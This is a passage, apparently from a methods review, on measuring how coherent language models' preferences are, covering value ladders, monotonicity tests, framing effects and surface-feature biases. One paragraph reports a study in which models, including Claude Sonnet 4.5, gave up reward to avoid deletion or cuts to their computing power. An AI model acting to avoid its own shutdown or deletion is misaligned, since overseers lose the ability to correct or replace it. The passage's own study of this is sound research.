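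The other two models also chose the cheaper room for the student in more than 95% of the questions. Some of their estimates were negative, such as Llama's estimate of −HK$190 for access to the club. Taken literally, this means Llama would pay to avoid access. But fewer than 12 of the 240 answers departed from the rule of choosing the cheaper room, so the estimate, though statistically significant, depends on a handful of choices.

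Willingness to pay can also be negative because of the price coefficient, which is the denominator of the ratio. Gemini's price coefficient turned positive when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying and added three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room. Willingness to pay was then negative for every amenity that made Gemini more likely to choose a room. Reusens and colleagues think that Gemini treated a higher price as a sign of comfort, but it may have just copied the examples. Under both explanations, the negative values don't show that the amenities made a room less likely to be chosen, so anyone reporting such ratios should report both coefficients.

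A price coefficient close to zero is just as misleading. With the business traveller and no examples, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the club was HK$92,562, in a hotel where no room cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate was so high mostly because price mattered little when somebody else was paying. A flat slope can inflate an exchange rate between lives in the same way.

A simple count would avoid these ratios. If higher floors and all the amenities count as improvements, about 19% of random pairs, or roughly 45 of the 240, should include a room that dominates the other. The share of those pairs in which a model chose the worse room, in each order, would measure its failures directly. Tervonen and colleagues found that three of the 28 dominance tests in their review arose this way, as by-products of the survey design.

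The last problem is sensitivity to flattering descriptions. The prompt said that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers mentioned only access to the club, its estimated value fell by about half in all three models. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, its value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. Some of the change in the club's value is reasonable, though, because a guest who doesn't know that it serves breakfast should pay less for access.

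## Improving one option step by step against a fixed alternative

When a model picks the cheapest of eight identical listings, the better option appears alongside the worse ones. Ajayi and colleagues designed a less direct test. They improved one outcome in small steps and had the model choose between each version, or tier, and the same unrelated alternative, called the fixed comparison. The tiers together form a value ladder. Each prompt shows the model only one tier, just as the people who chose between a bet and a certain $2 saw only one version of the bet.

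### The argument from transitivity

Suppose a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A. If its preferences are transitive, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

Most dominance tests have to assume that the chooser wants more of the attribute. Here the tester can check this by asking the model whether it prefers A+ to A. If it does, and then fails the test, its answers conflict with one another, whatever the tester thinks is good. Ajayi and colleagues allow for unusual exceptions, citing the philosopher Caspar Hare, who has written about options that a chooser cannot rank and may still be unable to rank after one is slightly improved.

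They tested the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent values emerge in language models as the models grow. A utility scale that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not fit new ones, so they wrote new versions of the listed outcomes and checked whether the preferences carried over.

### Building the ladders

The test requires outcomes with a property that can get better or worse by degrees. Dropping unsuitable categories, such as sports, left 181 outcomes in 12 categories. A second round of filtering removed another 35 outcomes. Most of these were yes-or-no events, such as the abolition of the Electoral College, changes with no agreed good direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus, or outcomes that vary only in number, such as sums of money. Removing the sums of money also prevents a model from passing just by picking the larger number.

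Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote ladders for the remaining 146 outcomes. The original sentence became tier 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Human reviewers then picked out 35 ladders that needed revision. This is the ladder for happiness, shortened from the one that Ajayi and colleagues published:

| Tier | What a human feels for ten minutes |
|---|---|
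| 7 | Happiness beyond anything felt before, with involuntary laughter, tears or smiling |
| 6 | Happiness equal to the best moments of the person's life |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness |
| 4 | "A human is happy for ten minutes." |
| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness |
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment |

If the property is harmful, as debt is, the ladder runs from most to least severe, so a higher tier should always be better.

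A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then checked the ladders in three ways. It compared every pair of tiers in both orders, for a total of 42 questions per ladder, and at most two answers could contradict the intended order. It also ranked all seven tiers from a shuffled list, and the ranking had to match the intended order exactly. Finally, it examined each of the six steps ten times, arguing for and against the view that the step changed only the intended property, and then gave a verdict. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

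The audit was strict about the order of the tiers but lenient about unintended changes. The judge cleared all six steps in only 9 of the 146 ladders. Another 115 were inconclusive, and Ajayi and colleagues kept those unless they failed another check, because they wanted strong evidence before discarding a ladder. At least 91 of the final 100 therefore contain a step that the judge did not clear. This means the audit gives only limited support for the second premise of a monotonicity test, that nothing else important changed.

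### Seven win rates and four measures

Every ladder used the same 30 fixed comparisons, which came from other outcomes on the original list. Each model chose between each of the seven tiers and each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. That makes 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison gives a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, for a total of 3,000 curves per model.

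Ajayi and colleagues treat strict monotonicity as their main measure. A curve passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

and a single dip anywhere makes it fail. Since a curve can fail because of one small dip in a long climb, they added three gentler measures.

One measure is isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction. Its score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the win rates that the curve explains. Both a rising and a falling curve were fitted, and the better fit was kept. Seven random numbers would score about 0.27 on average if the direction were fixed in advance, and at most about 0.53 on average if the better direction were chosen afterward.

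The Jonckheere–Terpstra test uses the individual trials instead of the seven averages. It compares the trials at each tier with those at every higher tier to check whether the model chooses the ladder option more often at higher tiers, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

The last measure is prediction. For each ladder, they fitted

P(choosing tier t over comparison c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α + β(t − 4) + γ_c]))

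to 80% of the 210 pairs of tier and comparison, and predicted the rest. Here α sets the general level, β is the effect of moving up one tier, and γ_c allows for some comparisons being harder to beat than others. They scored the predictions by the chance that a trial in which the model chose the ladder option had a higher predicted probability than a trial in which it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Since γ_c alone can predict a good deal, they also shuffled the tier labels 200 times and repeated the exercise to see how well the formula did without real information about the tiers.

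### High accuracy, uneven curves

When models compared tiers directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When they instead compared the tiers with fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of curves were strictly monotone. The share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, a Z.ai model not trained as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

The other measures show that the tiers did affect the choices. The average isotonic fit was 0.932, and 77.2% of curves had a statistically significant upward trend. The average prediction score was 0.918, compared with 0.664 with shuffled labels. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to how good an outcome is, but that these responses don't form a consistent ordering.

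One example compares each tier of the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. With GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the assistant version of the model, the happiness option's win rate fell from tier 3 to tier 4 and again from tier 6 to tier 7. Tier 4 uses the original short sentence, while the other six tiers use longer ones, so the first drop could be a response to the wording.

They tested six models with reasoning both off and on:

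| Model | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on | Significant upward trends, off | Significant upward trends, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
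| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Reasoning raised the share of monotone curves in five of the six models, with the largest gains in the GPT-5.4 family. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three in that family, did better with reasoning than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did without it. The families aren't fully comparable, because the GPT-5.4 models were limited to 150 or 200 output tokens when reasoning and the others to 3,000.

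Model size did not have the effect that Mazeika and colleagues had reported. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings, and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), beat GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) may itself make values more coherent, but the experiment does not test this.

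### Two scores on different scales

The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% is less dramatic than it looks. The first figure is an average over single questions, while the second is the share of curves with no dip at any of six steps. A single dip excludes a curve from that share, so the second figure can be much lower than the first.

The direct comparisons can be scored in the same all-or-nothing way. Across the 15 configurations with such data, Ajayi and colleagues list 817 of 1,500 ladders (54%) on which the model got all 42 answers right. This test offers more chances for error than producing a curve without dips, which involves only six steps. Still, models made at least one error on nearly half of the ladders even when they could see both tiers. Selection also raises the 97.3% figure, because the audit had removed the ladders on which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the intended order.

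A dip is also weaker evidence than a cycle. If a model chooses tier 4 over saving the alligator 90% of the time and tier 5 only 80% of the time, the curve fails the monotonicity test. But the model still prefers both tiers to saving the alligator, so there is no cycle. The transitivity argument yields a cycle only when the win rate falls from above 50% to below it.

Strict monotonicity rests on a more demanding principle, strong stochastic transitivity. It states that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. A chooser who obeys the logit rule also satisfies this principle, so it is fair to test, but a chooser can violate it without having any cyclic preferences. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure that counts significant crossings of the 50% line, but they give no results for it.

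### How often a perfect chooser would fail

Random error can also produce a dip. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a pass with a curve that rises at every step, from 0.10 at tier 1 to 0.90 at tier 7. Suppose its seven values are a chooser's true win rates, and a tester estimates each from 20 independent answers.

At the first step, the true rate rises by 0.10. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of

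√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 20] ≈ 0.112

An estimate from 20 answers can only move in jumps of 0.05, so a normal approximation should put the border between a tie and a fall halfway, at −0.025. The chance of no fall is then Φ((0.10 + 0.025) / 0.112), or about 0.87. The same calculation for all six steps gives:

| Step | True win rates | Chance that the estimate doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 to 2 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.87 |
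| Tier 2 to 3 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Tier 3 to 4 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Tier 4 to 5 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Tier 5 to 6 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Tier 6 to 7 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.93 |

Multiplying the six chances gives about 0.44. The true chance of passing is a little lower because neighbouring steps share a tier. If tier 4 happens to score too high, the step up to it is more likely to pass, but the next step is less likely to. So this chooser would fail more often than not, even though its preferences are perfectly monotone. With 200 answers per tier instead of 20, it would pass about 98% of the time.

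Collecting more answers would be cheap for some models but not for others. The 420,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B cost less than a dollar, while those from Opus 4.6 with reasoning cost $924.

### What temperature 0 changes

The calculation applies only partly to this experiment, because the 20 trials were not independent. At temperature 0, ten repetitions of the same question in the same order should all give the same answer. The win rate can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the model chooses the ladder option in neither order, one order or both. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. If a model always repeats its answers, a dip reflects a repeatable change of answer in at least one order, not sampling error.

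*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that in practice, models reached through a provider's interface can still give different answers to the same question at temperature 0. These small variations matter most when two answers have nearly equal scores, which is also when a dip is most likely. The contribution of random error is therefore somewhere between zero and what the calculation implies. Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling test that would help estimate it, along with a count of dips too large to be chance, but they don't report the results of either.

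Temperature 0 also magnifies small changes. If the probability of choosing the ladder option falls from 51% to 49% in one order, the count in that order falls from ten out of ten to zero, which looks like a complete reversal. At temperature 1, the same change would be almost invisible.

The repeated answers also make the trend test overstate the evidence for a trend. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it sees the same question, and chooses the ladder option only at tier 7 and only in one of the two orders. The test treats its answers as 140 separate trials, with all ten choices of the ladder option at the highest tier, and finds an overwhelming trend. But the model has answered only 14 different questions and chosen the ladder option once, and a single choice placed at random would land on the top tier one time in seven. The share of curves with a significant trend, 77.2%, is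 therefore probably an overestimate. The prediction test is sounder here because it kept all 20 trials for a given tier and comparison together when splitting the data and shuffling the labels.

### Flat curves pass

A flat curve never falls, so it passes the main test. A model that always answers "A" would have a pooled win rate of 50% at all seven tiers, and all 3,000 of its curves would pass. If a model chose each answer by a fair coin toss, its answers would also be unrelated to the tiers, but only about one in 550 of its curves would pass.

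A curve can stay flat at 0% or 100% because the fixed alternative is much better or much worse than every tier. A sensible chooser will take ten minutes of happiness at any intensity over a disaster, and will turn down every tier if the alternative is a great benefit to millions of people. Both curves are coherent, but neither shows whether the chooser cares about the difference between tiers.

This matters most for Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate. Its average win rates hardly changed from tier to tier, and it had the fewest significant trends of any model. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves were monotone, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend. So at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant trend, which is more than a quarter of those that passed. A curve that never falls over 140 trials and shows no significant trend must be flat or nearly flat.

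Opus 4.6 could tell the tiers apart, since it chose the better one in more than 98% of direct comparisons. The most likely explanation is that many of the fixed alternatives were too good or too bad for the tier to matter. The prediction scores support this. With the tier labels shuffled, the formula still scored 0.76 for Opus 4.6, higher than for any other model, because the fixed alternative alone was often enough to predict the choice.

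The pattern extends across the 16 configurations, where the share of monotone curves and the share of significant trends correlate at about −0.5. In all six models tested with and without reasoning, turning it on reduced the share of significant trends, even where it greatly increased the share of monotone curves. Reasoning may make a model's ordering more consistent, or it may lead the model to choose the same option at every tier on more questions, which produces more flat curves. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of flat curves would, as would the share of non-flat curves that are monotone.

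Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, made the opposite choice about flat responses. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five of the six scenarios, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion or a cut in computing power, with a severity between 0 and 10. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up one point, so the reward stays fixed while the penalty grows. In the sixth scenario, picking 2 earns free time. They collected 50 answers at each level of severity from eight models.

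They classed 26 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario as showing no trade-off, and did not count these as coherent. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, made the same choices however severe the cut in computing power, so it would get a perfect score for strict monotonicity in that scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a more informative response to the threat of deletion, taking the three points when the risk was below 50% and giving up a point when it was 50% or higher.

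However, their classification criteria are also strict enough that small irregularities can count against a result. When the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking three points to never taking them as severity changed. The change wasn't regular enough to count as a clean switch, so they classed the result as a weak trade-off.

The simplest improvement to the ladder test would be to find alternatives that the model ranks between tier 1 and tier 7 of each ladder, and use only those. A coherent model's win rate would then have to rise along every ladder, so an unchanging win rate would count as a failure.

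### Comparisons between models and topics

GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score in the study, but Ajayi and colleagues measured it differently. They scored it from its next-token probabilities, whereas the other models gave written answers. If they used the raw probabilities, two tiers would almost never tie, so a dip of a thousandth would make a curve fail when it might have passed as a plateau in another model. GLM-4.5 Base was clearly not choosing at random, because 87.4% of its curves had significant upward trends, the second-highest share of any model.

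Ajayi and colleagues see the jump in the share of monotone curves, from 10.1% in the base model to 79.5% in its assistant version, as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible personas and later training selects from them. That may be true, but an unknown part of the jump could come from the change of method. Excluding the base model raises the average share from 59.5% to 62.8%.

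The evidence against preferences becoming more monotone with scale has a similar weakness. It comes mainly from comparing three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a measure that gives flat curves high scores. In direct comparisons between tiers, accuracy in the same family rose with size, from 95.8% for Nano to 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for the full model without reasoning. The results are a good reason to doubt that larger models always have more monotone preferences, but they don't show that size is irrelevant.

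Differences between topics are harder still to interpret. With reasoning off, on average 68% of a model's curves were monotone for outcomes about life and species, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements about religion and freedom found in their training text. They argue that imprecision alone would have affected all topics equally.

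Of the hundred ladders, only one covered religion, three covered personal freedom, and four covered life and species. The religion ladder produced 30 curves per model, all using the same seven sentences. If one of those sentences is unappealing, it can cause a dip in all 30 curves, so they are closer to one observation than to 30.

Imprecision would also affect some topics more than others. Random variation is largest when a win rate is near 50% and disappears at 0% or 100%. A topic whose options win or lose nearly every comparison will therefore have few dips, however it appears in the training text. Saving lives could easily be such a topic, although the topic averages alone can't confirm this. United States politics, with 29 ladders, would be a better topic for finding effects of disagreement.

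### One noisy ordering or several

These objections explain some of the reversals, but probably not all. A model that gives the same answers when rerun at temperature 0, and still chooses tier 4 over the alligator and the alligator over tier 5, has a real inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that inconsistencies of this general kind might arise because a model answers from several orderings, each of them consistent, and uses different ones on different occasions.

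The idea comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a chooser uses each of these orderings a third of the time:

- x over y over z
- y over z over x
- z over x over y

The model will prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two-thirds of the time. These averages form a cycle, even though none of the three orderings contains one.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair many times, in both orders, with four versions of the prompt and randomly chosen letters as labels. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

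They first checked whether one ordering plus noise could produce such results. They measured how far the win rates departed from strong stochastic transitivity, then did the same for simulated choosers whose win rates depended only on the gap between two items on a single scale. The real departures were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. They remained larger within each combination of prompt and order, so the prompts and the position effect can't fully explain them.

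This result rules out only choosers with a single ordering and the same amount of noise on every item, which is a narrower class than Chawla and colleagues suggest. In the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, each outcome has its own variance, so a chooser with a single ordering can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0.5 and almost no variance, and a third has a utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the first beats the second nearly every time but beats the third only 54% of the time. True cycles, like the one with the athlete, are stronger evidence, because no Thurstonian model of this kind can produce them.

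They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k · [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))]

Here π_k is how often the model uses ordering k, θ_ik is the score of item i in that ordering, and α_k is the chance that the model guesses. To guard against overfitting, they hid all the answers for one fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ordering did, and the gains were largest on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

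Some models needed only one ordering. Gemma 4 31B used one for the car dilemmas, cities and isotopes, but about three for jokes. It also departed significantly from strong transitivity on the isotopes. This is a problem for the theory, because several orderings can't explain an inconsistency in a model that apparently has only one.

Several orderings can also reflect confusion about facts rather than several sets of values. City populations have right answers, yet four of the seven models needed more than two orderings for them. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it used most. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed the orderings by any independent method, such as studying the models' reasoning, and that errors shared between related items could produce a similar pattern.

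For value ladders, the theory predicts that improving A can't lower its win rate against B if every ordering in the mixture puts A+ above A, because A+ then beats B in every ordering in which A does. A mixture can easily produce cycles among unrelated outcomes, but it can produce a reversal on a ladder only if some of its orderings rank the tiers the wrong way round.

We can also limit the size of the reversal. An ordering in which A beats B but A+ does not must put A above A+. If the model draws its orderings from the same mix for every question, then

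P(A over B) − P(A+ over B) ≤ P(A over A+)

The right-hand side is the rate at which the model picks the worse tier in a direct comparison. If that rate is 3%, improving the tier can lower the win rate by at most three percentage points, whatever the mixture of orderings.

Ajayi and colleagues collected both kinds of answer, but at temperature 0, which shows only the more likely answer and not how often the model would have given the other. Repeating the test at temperature 1, with a few hundred answers per pair, would show how often the model gives each answer. A drop within the limit could come from a minority ordering that ranks the tiers differently. A drop well beyond it would mean that the mix of orderings changes with the sentence the model is given, or that the model isn't choosing by orderings at all.

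## Telling a response to the feature from a response to the wording

A value ladder changes the amount and the wording together, so either could cause a dip in the win rate. The usual remedy in experimental design is to write every amount in every wording. The tester can then vary each one while holding the other fixed, and check whether the effect of the amount depends on the wording.

### A worked example

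Suppose a model chooses between a clinic and a fixed comparison, such as a new swimming pool for the town. The clinic treats either 200 or 300 patients, and the tester describes it in one of two ways:

- Plain: "A clinic treats 200 patients a year free of charge."
- Vivid: "Each year, 200 patients walk into a clinic, get treatment and leave without owing a penny."

These win rates for the clinic are invented:

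| Wording | 200 patients | 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 55% |
| Vivid | 60% | 73% |

The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Under the logit rule, they equal the gap in value between the clinic and the pool, so effects on value can be added and subtracted on this scale. The log-odds in the plain row are −0.405 and 0.201, and those in the vivid row are 0.405 and 0.995.

- Effect of amount: 0.201 − (−0.405) = 0.606 in the plain wording and 0.995 − 0.405 = 0.590 in the vivid one, or 0.60 on average.
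- Effect of wording: 0.405 − (−0.405) = 0.810 for 200 patients and 0.995 − 0.201 = 0.794 for 300, or 0.80 on average.
- Interaction: 0.590 − 0.606 = −0.02, so the amount matters about equally in both wordings.

A gain of 0.606 in log-odds raises a win rate from 40% to 55%, but from 90% to only 94%. A tester who subtracted percentages might wrongly conclude that the number of patients no longer affected the model's choices. To remove a position effect, the tester can calculate the log-odds for each order of the options and average them.

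If the tester had written only two of the four sentences, a vivid one for the smaller clinic and a plain one for the larger, the win rate would fall from 60% to 55%. The model would appear to violate monotonicity even though it prefers the larger clinic under both wordings. The change in log-odds is the effect of amount minus the effect of wording, 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. If the styles were swapped, the win rate would rise from 40% to 73%. That would look like a strong response to the number of patients, although more than half of the rise would come from the wording.

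Other invented results would support other readings:

| Reading | 200 plain | 300 plain | 200 vivid | 300 vivid | Amount | Wording | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amount matters | 40% | 55% | 40% | 55% | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the wording matters | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Both matter, independently | 40% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| The amount matters only in the vivid wording | 40% | 40% | 60% | 73% | 0.29 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
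| The amount has opposite effects | 40% | 55% | 60% | 45% | 0 | 0.20 | −1.21 |

If the amount matters only in the vivid wording, the model may have overlooked the number in the plain sentence. In the last row, the amount affects the model's choices, but its average effect is zero, so reporting only the averages would hide this. Perhaps 300 people walking into a clinic suggests a crowded waiting room, so the vivid wording changes what the number implies.

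Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. With 200 independent answers in each cell of the worked example, the standard error is about 0.15 for the effect of amount and 0.30 for the interaction. With 20 answers per cell, the standard errors are about 0.47 and 0.93, too large to detect effects of this size. Running the model at temperature 0 doesn't help, because it usually gives the same answer every time, and a win rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. The tester has to sample at a higher temperature or read the model's scores directly.

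### The short sentence in the middle of the ladder

In the happiness ladder, tier 4 is the short original sentence, while the other tiers mostly compare the feeling with the person's usual moods or best moments. From tier 1 to tier 7, the sentences in the full text that Ajayi and colleagues published have 23, 17, 22, 7, 29, 27 and 41 words. The instructions for writing the ladders covered the order of the tiers, their shared meaning and the distinctness of each step, but not length or style.

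GLM-4.5 Hybrid's first dip against the alligator came at tier 4, where the wording changes from a long comparative sentence to the short plain one. A model that favoured longer options would produce this dip, but it should also dip from tier 1 to tier 2 and from tier 5 to tier 6, where the sentences also get shorter. GLM-4.5 Hybrid did neither, and its other dip came at tier 7, which has the longest sentence. Length alone therefore explains the whole curve poorly, though the change of style could still explain the dip at tier 4.

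The plain sentence also leaves open how happy the person is. A model might take "happy" to mean something no stronger than the mild happiness of tier 3, which would be a difference in meaning and not in style. To separate these possibilities, a tester could write both tiers in both styles:

| Style | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | A human is mildly happy for ten minutes. | A human is happy for ten minutes. |
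| Long | The published sentence | A human feels an ordinary happiness, about the middle of what they would usually call being happy, for ten minutes. |

If the win rate against the alligator rises from tier 3 to tier 4 within each style, the change of style caused the published dip. If it falls within both, the model's response to the content doesn't follow the order of the tiers. If it falls only in the short style, that would suggest the bare word "happy" is the cause.

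The existing data could provide a first check, because all 100 ladders have their original sentence at tier 4. If models favour elaborate sentences, dips should cluster between tiers 3 and 4, followed by unusually large rises to tier 5. If they favour plain ones, dips should cluster between tiers 4 and 5. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to surface features of the prompt may explain some of the incoherence, but they don't report where the dips occur.

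Writing all seven tiers as seven-word sentences would leave room for little more than adjectives to convey intensity, and the human reviewers sent back ladders that relied on adjectives instead of changing the property more substantively. It would be better to replace the original sentence with one as detailed as its neighbours.

### How description alone changes people's valuations

Consumer researchers have long tested the effect of wording by describing the same amount in different ways. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth asked consumers to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated the "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference shrank when they tasted the meat. A framing effect caused by changing the description of a single attribute is called attribute framing.

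Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, had found that "percent lean" brought more favourable associations to mind than "percent fat", and suggested that these associations produce the effect. Another possible explanation is that shoppers take the seller's decision to mention fat as a hint that the meat is fatty. The tasting result fits both explanations, since tasting the beef provides better evidence than either a hint or an association. The effect also varies with the question asked. In later research on food, positive labels improved people's attitudes but had little average effect on what they said they would buy.

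Adding beef with a second fat content would turn the beef experiment into a crossed design. The leaner beef could be labelled "85% lean" or "15% fat", so the better product would have the larger number under one label and the smaller number under the other. A shopper who liked large numbers would rank the two products correctly when the labels gave lean content and wrongly when they gave fat content.

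Changing the unit also changes the number without changing the amount. Burson, Larrick and Lynch, in *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other* (2009), asked 106 students to compare two phone plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped calls | 4.2 per 100, or 42 per 1,000 | 6.5 per 100, or 65 per 1,000 |
| Price | $32 a month, or $384 a year | $27 a month, or $324 a year |

When students saw dropped calls per 100 and the price per year, 53% preferred the cheaper Plan B and 31% preferred Plan A. When they saw dropped calls per 1,000 and the price per month, 69% preferred the more reliable Plan A and 23% preferred Plan B. In both cases, more students preferred the plan that was better on the attribute shown in larger numbers.

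In a second experiment with a crossed design, Burson and colleagues told 63 students the monthly price of an average film rental plan and asked what they would pay for another plan that added either more or fewer new films. The average plan cost $10 when the other plan was better and $12 when it was worse. Half the students saw the number of new films per week (7 or 9) and half saw the number per year (364 or 468).

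| Plan | Films per week | Films per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | $11.55 | $13.82 |
| Worse than average | $9.20 | $8.83 |
| Difference | $2.35 | $4.99 |

The interaction is $4.99 − $2.35 = $2.64. The students offered more for the better plan in both units, so their prices satisfy monotonicity, but the yearly figures roughly doubled the price difference between the plans.

Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts (2011), in *How to Make a 29% Increase Look Bigger*, found a similar effect with snacks. More people chose a healthy snack when the energy content was in kilojoules, which give larger numbers than kilocalories. In a working paper from the same year, Pandelaere and Briers (2011) reported that the effect disappeared when people saw the same information on different scales.

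Showing people the options side by side usually removes the less-is-better effect, but it doesn't remove the unit effect. Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017), in *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect*, found that the unit effect appeared when people evaluated options at the same time and weakened when they evaluated them one after another. Their explanation is that people who compare options tend to ignore whatever the options share. If both warranties are in months, people ignore the word "months" and compare only the numbers.

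### Choosing between names and between numbers

Language models favour some wordings even when the options don't offer an amount of anything. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two numbers, first names or fictional cities they preferred. The numbers were a random sample from 0 to 999, and the names were the most common women's and men's names in the 2020 US census. For each kind of item, the researchers formed 200 pairs and asked about each pair in both orders, using 50 versions of the question, for a total of 20,000 choices per model.

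The table shows how often the option with each feature won, across five models. It leaves out pairs in which neither option had the advantage.

| Feature of the option | Win rate |
|---|---|
| **Numbers** | |
| Larger number | 70–79% |
| Prime | 60–73% |
| Multiple of 10 | 37–52% |
| Shown first | 48–63% |
| **Names** | |
| Starts with a vowel | 60–76% |
| More common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
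| More common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| Higher share of soft-sounding letters | 53–62% |
| Earlier in the alphabet | 50–59% |
| Longer | 48–56% |
| Shown first | 51–82% |

The soft-sounding letters explain the title, since people tend to match "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. The 82% for the name shown first came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model; no other model exceeded 57%. Length made little difference for first names, but models chose the longer fictional city name only 39% to 43% of the time. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of length once and subtract the same amount from every result.

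Such features also overlap. A larger number usually has a larger digit sum, for example, so it isn't clear which one a model is responding to. Blumer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that estimates each feature's contribution with the others held constant. They then built new pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the rest. The regression predicted the win rates in these new pairs well, with an average error of about 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names.

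The matched pairs reversed one of the results in the table. Multiples of 10 were neutral or unpopular in the random pairs, but in the matched pairs their win rate was 31 to 35 points above 50%. This is probably because the models also favoured primes and high digit sums, and a multiple of 10 is never prime and ends in a zero, which lowers its digit sum. An uncontrolled comparison can therefore show a surface effect in the wrong direction.

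The 50 questions were supposed to mean the same thing, but they did not all produce the same choices. When the question was "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly sorted the options, choosing the smaller number or, in the version for names, the name earlier in the alphabet. Another outlier, which asked for the model's preferred option, has no obvious explanation.

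Using an older set of pairs, Blumer and colleagues also estimated the smallest share of choices that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. When the options were numbers, this share was 0.2% with the question about which to put first, and a third with a question about which number the model would "personally fancy". The model gave its most consistent answers to a question it treated as a sorting exercise, which is a good reason not to take consistency as evidence of values.

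Applying these win rates directly to a test about clinics would be a mistake, because only surface features could decide the choices that produced them. Surface features probably matter less when the options differ in something important, just as a position effect decides choices between identical portfolios but not between a good one and a clearly worse one. If the effect did carry over in full, the 70% to 79% win rate for the larger number, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.8 to 1.3, would far outweigh the effect of amount in the worked example.

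### Giving up money for a popular currency

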